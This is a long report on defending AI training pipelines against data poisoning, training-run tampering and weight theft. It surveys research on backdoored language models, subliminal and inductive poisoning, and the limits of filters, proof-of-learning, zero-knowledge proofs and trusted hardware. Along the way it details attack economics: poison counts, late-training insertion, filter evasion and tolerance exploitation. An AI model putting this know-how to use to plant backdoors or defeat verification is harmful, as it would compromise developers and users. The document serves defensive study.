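Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Half of the models, including all the largest, were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. This came to 260 billion tokens for the largest models. The rest were trained on half or twice as much data for their size. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through each dataset. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

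The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned two existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

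250 poisoned documents may not be enough to plant other kinds of backdoor. Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and of little use to a spy. The researchers didn't put their pre-trained models through realistic post-training, and in a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison planted a backdoor that made the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if it ran the command at least once. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, the attack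 on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string of symbols. The agent almost never ran the command without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests showed no sign of the backdoor.

A useful backdoor can therefore survive clean post-training, but poisoning 0.1% of that dataset took about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for a similar model trained on the larger number. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. Success rose with model size throughout, so a much larger model might need fewer poisoned documents. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model the size of a leading commercial one.

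### What a filter has to achieve

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to show how accurate a filter would have to be. By their count, about 287,000 poisoned tokens (250 documents of 1,150 tokens each) are enough for a backdoor. An attacker must plant that number divided by the share of poison the filter misses. If the filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker must plant 287 million tokens (287,000 ÷ 0.001). That is only 0.00029% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, the size they think would suit a model with 5 trillion parameters. If the filter removes 99%, 29 million tokens are enough.

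The document length in this example is too low, but correcting it makes little difference. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which raises the answer to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%. The more important problems are that the imagined model is almost 400 times larger than any they tested, and that the calculation relies on results for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish.

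The tiny percentage also makes the attack sound easier than it would be. Because of the filter, the attacker has to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250, which takes more work and is easier to notice.

The calculation also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document. An attacker who knows how the filter works will write documents that pass it, and then 250 may again be enough, even if the filter works well against other attackers' documents. The developer should therefore restrict who can read the filter's code. On the other hand, 250,000 documents that train the model to do the same thing probably resemble one another, so an engineer who finds one might find the rest.

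Finally, Banerjee and Aarne assume that the filter never removes clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If it wrongly removed 1% of the corpus, it would discard a trillion clean tokens along with the 287 million poisoned ones. Only about one in 3,500 of the discarded tokens would be poisoned, so reviewing them by hand would have an even lower success rate than investigating everyone who fails a polygraph.

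### Getting poison into the corpus

Most web text never reaches a training run, which is another obstacle for an attacker on the public web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) estimated the odds that text posted in website comments gets through. It found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of crawled pages. In a simulation of poisoned comments on such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the standard quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, which automated posting could manage. If a separate filter also removed 99.9% of the remaining poison, the attacker would have to try about 190 million pages.

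These estimates are rough. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, so moderators and spam blockers had no chance to intervene. Their comments averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document study, so 250 of them may not have the same effect. But most of the 190,000 attempts fail because the page has no comments, and an attacker could skip those pages.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned data that favoured one company over a rival. The data shifted the models' preferences, but post-training removed more of the effect from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor. The two groups planted different behaviours and measured them differently, so there is no general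 rule yet about whether size protects a model.

Developers sometimes have an AI model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the signal from unnatural-looking poison, such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning. Rewriting is worth doing against crude attacks, though it gives whoever controls the rewriting model influence over the whole corpus.

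### Checking that the filter works

A filter can stop working because of a bug or because someone has weakened it. To detect this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. A filter that misses one poisoned document in a thousand would still have a 90% chance of catching all of 100 planted samples. The developer would need to plant about 3,000 samples, and the filter would need to catch them all, for the developer to be 95% confident that it misses no more than one in a thousand.

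Even then, the result applies only to poison like the samples. A saboteur who knows what the samples look like can weaken the filter against other kinds of poison, so the people who maintain the filter shouldn't choose the samples or see them. The developer must also record the samples' hashes and remove any samples that get through, or the test will poison the model.

Whenever someone changes a filter, it is also useful to run the old and new versions on the same data. Before approving the new version, reviewers can read a sample of the documents that the old one rejected and the new one accepts. There are far fewer of these documents than in the whole corpus, and they show what the change does in practice.

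Banerjee and Aarne also suggest giving different filtering stages to different teams, so that one insider can't learn the whole system. They admit that this slows the work and that a few people would still know all of it. Those people should be in the highest vetting tier.

### Poison that looks like clean data

Some poisoned data contains nothing that a reader would object to. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on text the teacher wrote about something else. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told the teacher to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), students trained on the numbers sometimes came to favor the same animal, although the data never mentioned it. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and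 GPT-4.1 models, and in some smaller ones.

Subliminal learning is an unreliable way to tamper with a model. It usually fails unless the teacher and student derive from the same base model, and even then it doesn't appear consistently. The 2026 paper links the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that explanation holds, developers who train all the weights face less risk. They should still record which model wrote each synthetic example and take extra care with output from their own models.

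Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed the need for a shared base model. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday requests from a public dataset of 52,000 examples. They deleted every answer that referred to the target or seemed to praise it, then trained other models on the rest. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after this training when asked for its favourite country, religion or leader. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

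| Target | No real defence (10% of examples removed at random) | AI judge that knew the attack and the target | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

In this experiment, mentioned earlier, a fully informed judge removed at most 6% of the poisoned examples. The attack survived all 11 defences tried, although a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the Stalin version. Draganov and colleagues call the benefit of paraphrasing marginal, which slightly understates it. On the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the figure for the United Kingdom rose.

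The attack requires poisoning a large share of the training data. In the main experiments, all the training examples were poisoned. Success depended on the poison's share of the data, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This is the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found, so the filter arithmetic doesn't apply here. A stranger on the internet couldn't easily supply 40% of a post-training dataset, but a vendor could, or an insider who controls the model that writes synthetic data. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything. A fondness for Reagan is also very different from a secret loyalty, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists subliminal and inductive attacks among those that researchers still need to test as ways to instill one.

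With an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from its training data, so neither has to appear there. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on facts about Hitler led it to adopt a Hitler persona. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors. That now looks slightly too pessimistic, because Draganov and colleagues' informed judge caught every poisoned example in two datasets from Betley and colleagues' paper. However, the judge had information about the attack that a developer usually won't have.

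### Defences that don't rely on reading the text

A judge that reads training data for meaning may miss what a model would learn from it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that student models copy their teachers more at the level of individual activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, than at the level of meaning. Newer defences therefore use a model to measure what the data would teach.

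The most promising method for a data curator is SALVE, described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). Fine-tuning changes a model's weights until it predicts the training data well. SALVE keeps the weights fixed and searches for a system prompt that has the same effect. If the best prompt for predicting lists of numbers is about loving cats, the lists probably carry that preference. When the researchers diluted the poisoned data with unrelated text, SALVE identified the trait whenever the mixture could still change a student model. A curator can read the resulting prompt, which makes it more useful than an unexplained suspicion score.

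*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes several other approaches. Some researchers look for the harmful subset of a dataset. Others train models on several datasets for the same task and compare them. If only a minority of the datasets carry a trait, this keeps the trait from showing in the answers, but individual models can still learn it. Inoculation prompting adds to each training example an instruction that would produce the trait. The developer has to know the trait first, though SALVE might identify it.

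These results are weeks or months old and mostly concern the simple form of subliminal learning. A developer could try SALVE on each batch of post-training data now, but should not accept a batch just because SALVE finds nothing.

### Vendors and paid annotators

A developer may never learn the names of the annotators its data vendors pay to write or rate answers. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate such contractors, and that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning web data. Banerjee and Aarne want extra scrutiny of purchased data, but say that vendors still lack good ways to prove its integrity.

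Suppose 200 annotators write 250 examples each, for a total of 50,000. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the T5 model treat chosen phrases as negative. A single annotator could supply that many during normal work, so limiting each person's share wouldn't stop such an attack unless the limit was very low. A limit on each vendor's share would work better against Phantom Transfer, which needs a large part of the dataset.

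The developer can confirm that each annotator account belongs to a different real person, so that nobody can use several accounts to agree with their own ratings. This is cheaper and more useful than a full background check on every annotator, which would find little. The developer can then send the same rating task to several randomly chosen annotators and investigate anyone who often disagrees with the rest. Unannounced tasks with known answers catch carelessness and some crude sabotage. Written answers are harder to compare. An annotator may also have copied them from a chatbot, which would make the authorship record false and could introduce traits from an unknown model.

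The vendor should label every example with its annotator's number and sign each batch before sending it. If an annotator later turns out to be dishonest, the developer can find everything that person wrote and every model trained on it. This doesn't prevent the harm, but without the numbers the developer would have to distrust the whole batch.

### Where certified curators help

Certifying curators works best for private post-training data, because there are only a few ways to get data into it. Perhaps a dozen people at a company can accept a vendor's batch, change a filter or sign a manifest. That is few enough for the developer to vet thoroughly, and hashes make it hard for anyone else to alter the data after the curators approve it. Vetting matters because a disloyal curator can approve poisoned data that no filter detects, and its signatures will all be valid.

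It protects the filters for the same reason. Logs and planted samples may reveal that a maintainer has weakened a filter, but they won't reveal that someone described it to a friend.

Certification can do nothing about people who have already put poisoned text on the public web. Curators can favour sources with known authors and take less anonymous text, as Hu and colleagues suggest, but they would lose some useful material. An honest curator can also approve a poisoned dataset because it looks fine. The poisoned dataset that Draganov and colleagues made looked fine even to them.

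## Checking that a training run was the one declared

Approving a dataset achieves little if the training job uses something else. An engineer with access to the training machines could load extra examples, edit the code mid-run or replace a checkpoint, and the signatures on the approved dataset would still be valid. To rule this out, a developer has to show that the finished weights came from the declared data, code and settings, regardless of who ran the job.

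Training is a long chain of steps. At each step, the code uses a batch of data to update the model's weights and the optimiser state, which is a set of running averages that the training algorithm carries forward. Checking the run means confirming that it began with the declared starting weights, ran the declared code on the declared batch at every step, and ended with the weights of the finished model.

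### Logging the run and repeating parts of it

The basic method has five stages.

1. Before training, the developer hashes the dataset's manifest, the code, the settings, the starting weights and the random seed (the number that fixes the order of the data and other random choices). Several approvers sign the hashes.
2. During training, the system saves a checkpoint, including the optimiser state, at the end of each segment of perhaps a few hundred steps. It writes the checkpoint's hash to a log that the training staff cannot edit. Each log entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain.
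3. When the run is over, an independent team picks segments at random. By then it is too late for anyone to change the log to suit the choice.
4. For each chosen segment, the team loads the checkpoint from its start, confirms the hash, and runs the declared code on the declared batches.
5. The team compares its result with the logged checkpoint from the segment's end. It also confirms that the last hash in the log matches the finished model.

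A log proves little without the re-runs. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger of this kind and acknowledges that the ledger's checks show only that the records are intact, not that anyone did the computation correctly. A saboteur could train on poisoned data but list clean files in the log, and the record would still be intact. Re-running the segment would expose this, because the clean files would normally produce different weights.

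The starting weights need a check too. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to control training data, points out that a developer could train on other data first and start the log afterwards. The proposal suggests testing statistically whether the starting weights are random. A stricter option is to generate them from the declared seed, so that the independent team can regenerate them and compare hashes.

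Storing the checkpoints is expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, puts one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes. Saving a copy for each of a thousand segments would take about 810 terabytes, not counting the optimiser state, which is usually several times larger than the weights. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, saves space by keeping only the checkpoints for segments that the checkers draw, but then nobody can re-run a different segment if a suspicion arises a year later. For a major model, the developer should probably pay to store all the checkpoints.

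### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a run has N segments, an attacker has altered k of them, and the independent team re-runs m. If a re-run always exposes an altered segment, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N−k, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all m choices fall on unaltered segments. For a run of 1,000 segments, the formula gives these chances.

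| Altered segments | 10 re-run | 100 re-run | 500 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | About 10% | About 65% | 99.9% |
| 50 | About 40% | Over 99% | Practically 100% |

Re-running 100 of the 1,000 segments adds about 10% to the computing bill, or $10 million for a run that cost $100 million. This protects well against someone who interferes throughout the run, but it has a 90% chance of missing someone who alters only one segment. To have a 95% chance of catching that one alteration, the team would have to re-run 950 segments.

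An attacker may need to alter only one segment of the training run. Swapping a checkpoint counts as altering one segment, because a re-run from the previous checkpoint will not reproduce the new one. A backdoor may also need only a few hundred documents, and the best time to add them is near the end of training, since later training on clean data can weaken the backdoor.

The independent team should therefore always re-run the last segments, any segment in which someone restarted the job by hand, and as much of post-training as its budget allows. It can then sample the rest at random. An attacker who knows this will move to an earlier segment, which gives later training more time to weaken the backdoor.

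Shorter segments also make it easier to detect a change that lasts several steps. Suppose an attacker alters ten consecutive steps that lie within one long segment. Re-running 10% of the segments has a 10% chance of finding them. If every step were its own segment, the chance would be about 65% for the same amount of re-running, but the developer would have to save a checkpoint after every step. Banerjee and Aarne expect that such detailed records would create a serious storage bottleneck.

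### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers store the numbers used in training with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

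GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, split long sums among thousands of parallel units and may combine the results in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. Each training step builds on the last, so these differences grow. Even if two runs both follow the declaration, their hashes are unlikely to match.

A training run is even harder to reproduce on a different type of chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes. Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different chips also generate different random numbers from the same seed. A run can therefore be deterministic, giving the same result every time on the same machine, without being reproducible on other hardware.

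### Proof-of-learning and the room it leaves

One response is to accept a result that is close enough. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) formalized this, partly to settle disputes over who had trained a stolen model. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier re-runs some of the updates and accepts each one if the distance between the resulting weights and the logged weights is below a threshold. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that the threshold has to be larger than the ordinary error between honest re-runs, but far smaller than the distance between complete runs with different random choices.

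Researchers soon found ways to abuse the scheme. It works only if forging a proof takes more computation than training the model, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later papers demonstrated false proofs that took little computation to make. The scheme is also weak because different data can produce almost the same update, as *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses. An insider could train on a poisoned batch and log a clean one that passes the check. The poison would still affect the weights, but an investigator would find no trace of it in the log.

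A live log receives each hash while the run is in progress, which would make it harder for a forger to start from a finished model and invent a history for it. But someone who had already trained the poisoned model elsewhere could still send the log hashes from a made-up run that ends in that model.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured what an attacker can do within the tolerance. The attacker altered each update to push the model towards chosen wrong answers, as far as the check would allow. The targets were 100 examples on which the model only slightly preferred the right answer. With Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, the attack never worked when the verifier compared weights after every step. It worked on 13% of targets when the verifier compared them every 100 steps, on 31% at every 400 steps, and on all of them at every 2,000. With an image classifier, it worked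 on 60% of targets even when the verifier checked every step.

Changing answers when the model's top options were nearly tied is much easier than planting a secret loyalty, so these percentages don't apply to the worst kinds of tampering. They do show that spacing out checkpoints to save storage gives an attacker more room to tamper.

OVIG compares gradients, the changes to a model computed from a batch of data, and checks the whole spread of differences instead of a single distance. It stopped the attack at every spacing tested, but it doesn't cover tampering with the optimiser state, and a developer may have to recalibrate its limits after a major change to the model or hardware. Before Su and colleagues widened the limits, the check wrongly rejected almost 0.5% of honest steps in the worst case. If 0.5% of honest segments failed, an audit of 100 segments would flag at least one in about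 39% of honest runs. The wider limits produced no false alarms in the main attack tests.

OVIG also depends on money to discourage cheating. A company that trains a model for someone else pays a deposit, which it loses if an audit catches it cheating. Su and colleagues calculated that a deposit of about $493 would be enough in their example if 5% of the segments were re-run. This might deter a cloud company tempted to skip some of the work, but a foreign intelligence service would risk $493 for a 95% chance of getting one altered segment through.

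### Looking for traces of the data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed "proof-of-training-data", their term for any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. One of their methods relies on models temporarily overfitting recent training data. If a checkpoint shows no sign of overfitting to the examples listed in the log as the most recent, the log is probably false. They also had the trainer commit to a random seed in advance, so that it couldn't choose a convenient one later. Their checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

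The weakness of this statistical test is that the model may have learned other data as well as all the declared data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the test could not reliably detect added data, which is what a poisoner would supply. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the attack succeeded on 86% of its targets with or without the test. Both groups were promoting rival methods and ran their own versions of the test, but they found the same gap with different attacks.

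Liu and Sharma's own system adds a signed record to a log after every update. Each record contains hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights. During training, a separate program replays a random 1% of updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. An outsider can check the log without repeating the training.

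They report near-certain detection of poisoning, but their tests spread the poison evenly through the run. If 250 poisoned documents each fall in a different update, replaying 1% of updates has a 92% chance of catching at least one. If an attacker puts them all in ten updates, the chance drops to about 10%. At the document length Souly and colleagues used, the 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which could fit into a single update of a large run, and replay would then have a 1% chance of catching them. A backdoor planted that abruptly might not last, but it would be unwise to count on this.

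The system also assumes that the trainer can't forge the program that signs the log. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to hide how it works, but the program runs on machines the trainer controls. An insider who can study it for months has a reasonable chance of finding a way around it.

### Training that repeats exactly

If a re-run can reproduce the weights exactly, the team can compare hashes and needs no tolerance for small differences. An attacker who logs false data must then find a clean batch that produces the same result to the last bit. A mismatch isn't proof of sabotage, because chips sometimes miscalculate, so the team should repeat the segment on another machine before anyone accuses a colleague. An exact re-run might have helped settle what happened in the ByteDance case.

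Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got exactly matching results across three types of Nvidia GPU. They trained at a higher precision than they needed and recorded how the first machine rounded borderline numbers, so that the second could round them the same way. The largest model they tested was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

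Donaghy and colleagues have since done this for the whole pre-training of OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They replaced the standard mathematical operations with somewhat slower versions that always add numbers in the same order. They also made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines. Anyone can download the data, the code and the checkpoints saved every 100 steps, then repeat any step on an ordinary GPU or even an Apple laptop. Repeating the whole run on one such machine isn't feasible, so the team hopes many volunteers will each check a few steps. Re-running steps on a different make of chip also protects against a compromised driver that would produce the same false result on every machine using it.

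Most developers don't need to go that far, because they can keep some machines of the same type for re-runs. They also need to archive the software. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training library, guarantees matching results only within one release on one platform.

Estimates of how much determinism slows computation vary. *DASH* (2026) reports that attention, one of a language model's main operations, can lose up to 37.9% of its throughput when made deterministic, and offers a method that recovers some of the loss. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for the complete training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Larger models are harder to train deterministically because developers often divide each layer among several chips, and the deterministic settings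 now available for that arrangement reduce the communication bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%.

At least one leading developer has built deterministic software anyway. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes such software for pre-training, post-training and running the model, and reports minimal slowdown. The company wanted it mainly for finding bugs and keeping training stable. This is encouraging because a developer is more likely to maintain a security measure that its engineers find useful every day.

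Reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, is harder to re-run because the model learns from answers it generates during training, and the re-run has to generate the same answers. Small numerical differences can change a word, and then everything after it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, made answers repeatable, which slowed generation by about 34%, and helped extend the method to reinforcement learning.

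### Who does the re-run, and where

If the engineers who ran the training job also rerun it as the check, they can falsify both runs. Yonadav Shavit, who also worked on proof-of-training-data, addressed a version of this problem in his 2023 proposal for monitoring large training runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), he suggested running the checks on a neutral cluster of machines that the developer and the verifier both trust and have agreed to use.

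*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar approach in which devices on the network record traffic during the run and inspectors later repeat random samples in a facility with no outside connection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that a trainer who produces every hash could invent a consistent set for calculations that never took place. Traffic recorded by someone else ties the log to what the machines did.

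A developer can do something similar internally by giving the re-run to a team that reports to a different executive, uses its own small cluster, and builds the software from the approved source code. That team will need the training data and full checkpoints, so its members belong in the same vetting tier as the people who handle weights. The developer also has to protect a second copy of its secrets, so this safeguard against tampering makes theft somewhat easier.

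### Proofs that reveal nothing else

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. It first turns the calculation into a very large set of equations and commits to the numbers that solve them. It then answers random challenges about those numbers, which a developer with a false solution would almost certainly fail. Checking a proof takes seconds at most in many recent systems, but producing one is very slow.

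*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys what these proofs can now do. Its largest fine-tuning example covers models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, but only for LoRA. Proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slower speed, proving 2,000 steps would take almost six days on one GPU. Proofs for ordinary training, which changes all the weights, are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes for each iteration on VGG-11, an image-recognition network from the 2010s.

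Liang and colleagues get faster proofs by proving how well a finished checkpoint scores on a test. The developer commits to the checkpoint before an auditor picks the test text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves the checkpoint's score on that text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations the researchers measured took 131 seconds. But the proof doesn't show how the model was trained, and a good score doesn't rule out a backdoor.

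Existing proofs also replace a GPU's rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so they verify a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system that would check the GPU's actual arithmetic for models with hundreds of billions of parameters and would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training. They estimate that a deployable prototype is about three years away and list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and are now common among the largest systems.

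A developer checking its own staff gains little from these proofs that it couldn't get from a re-run, because it can let its auditors see the data. The proofs would be more useful to an outsider to whom the developer doesn't want to show anything.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the program also hashes its input data and the resulting weights, a verifier can learn which code turned which data into which model without repeating the training.

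In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison (2025) presented a commercial version built by her company, EQTY Lab, for Nvidia and Intel chips. It issues certificates stating what data and code a job used and where it ran. She said it adds 10% to the computing a job needs, which is the vendor's own figure. At that rate, it would need far less extra computing than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and how it handles the keys.

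Scale is a problem here too. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that current versions are typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Some researchers therefore use protected hardware only for spot checks. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), ordinary GPUs do the fine-tuning and record hashes at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The customer later chooses a few blocks and steps for the protected hardware to recompute. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design in which the protected hardware recomputes a random subset of steps and stops the run if the results differ too much. Both methods re-run segments of training, so the sampling formula applies to them too.

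In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on trusted hardware, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory to intercept the traffic. The device for Battering RAM cost about $50. TEE.fail needed less than $1,000 of equipment, worked on recent servers with DDR5 memory, and extracted keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. It also undermined Nvidia's protections for GPUs. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a statement that the approved code ran when it didn't.

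Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Unlike an intruder on the network, a data-centre technician can install such a device. A developer that relies on attestation should therefore vet the people who can open its servers, lock or seal the machines, and send two people to do repairs. The AViD report likewise recommends enclosures that prevent or at least record physical interference.

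### What each method can handle

| Method | Reported by | Largest example | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-run on any common hardware | Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters, all of pre-training | Slower arithmetic |
| Signed fingerprints, 1% of updates replayed | Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time |
| Re-run with a tolerance, 5% of segments | Su and colleagues | One component of a 4-billion-parameter model | 14.3% more computing |
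| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Xia and colleagues | 13 billion parameters, LoRA only | About 1,000 times the training step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

Nobody has published a demonstration of any of these methods at the scale of the largest current models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Exact re-running is probably the closest to ready, because it needs only a second set of machines and deterministic software of the kind DeepSeek describes, with no new cryptography. A developer could start with post-training, where the runs are usually shorter and an insider has the most control over the data.

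### Faithfully following a harmful recipe

If a developer re-ran every segment and every hash matched, it would no longer have to trust the engineers who operate the training machines not to tamper with the weights, because they could not change the result unnoticed without also corrupting the independent re-run. This is a much stronger assurance than any background check on those engineers could give.

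Repeating the training run would not help against someone who had poisoned the approved dataset. The independent team would load the same poisoned examples, run the same code and get the same backdoored model, with a matching hash. Draganov and colleagues' dataset of harmless-looking answers would make a model favour the United Kingdom just as reliably the second time. Repeating the run also would not catch a malicious line of training code that reviewers had missed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which describes zero-knowledge proofs tied to a particular dataset, calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

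Even a perfect proof shows only that the developer followed its declared recipe. Someone still has to judge whether the data and code in that recipe are safe.

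## Guarding and signing the model weights

Verifying a training run, even perfectly, does not protect the weights afterwards. The developer stores them, copies them to the machines that answer users, and often trains them further. At any of these steps, someone could steal the weights or replace them with a different model. Security plans for weights have mostly dealt with theft.

### Theft and replacement

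*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard reference on theft, explicitly leaves the integrity of models outside its scope. But preventing theft also makes it harder to replace a model, because an attacker who wants a convincing replacement will usually start from the real weights and train them a little further on poisoned examples. Preventing theft doesn't help if the weights are already public, or if the attacker is an insider who can do the extra training on the company's own machines.

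Some controls work against theft or tampering but not both. A thief has to get a very large file out, so the developer can limit how much data leaves the server. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, because a thief could round the weights or take only some of them. At a tenth of the size, copying would still take about 29 years.

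Someone replacing a model needs to get data in. In the same RAND example, approved researchers can upload any code and data to the server that holds the weights. To protect integrity as well, the developer would have to stop the uploaded code from writing to the approved copy of the weights.

| Control | Against theft | Against replacement or alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Few people with access | Helps | Helps, if it covers writing as well as reading |
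| Two approvals for code that handles the weights | Helps | Helps |
| Logs that nobody can edit | Help to trace a copy | Help to trace a change |
| Encrypted storage | Helps, unless the thief can use the key | Helps little if the attacker can use the key |
| Limit on outgoing data | Helps | No effect |
| Hashes and signatures | No effect, since a stolen copy is still validly signed | Reveal the change |

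### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Attackers can run unauthorised code, steal credentials, break the access control system, or go around it, for example by finding a forgotten copy. They can use methods specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. They can also eavesdrop, break into buildings, corrupt suppliers or recruit staff. One unguarded route may be enough, so excellent software security won't protect the weights from an engineer who takes bribes.

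The experts estimated how often each method would work against an ordinary technology company with basic security. They gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of bribing or persuading an employee to help, the most capable criminal groups 60% to 80%, and a top-priority state operation over 80%. They gave criminals at most a 20% chance of placing an agent among the job candidates, and a top-priority state operation over 80%. These figures are rough averages of opinions that varied widely, particularly on recruitment.

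RAND also points out that recruiters don't have to reveal whom they work for. They can tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the stolen material will help slow it down. Vetting that looks for sympathy with a foreign state could easily miss this employee, who doesn't know a foreign state is involved.

RAND's five levels match the defences to the attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Access to the weights | Measures for staff |
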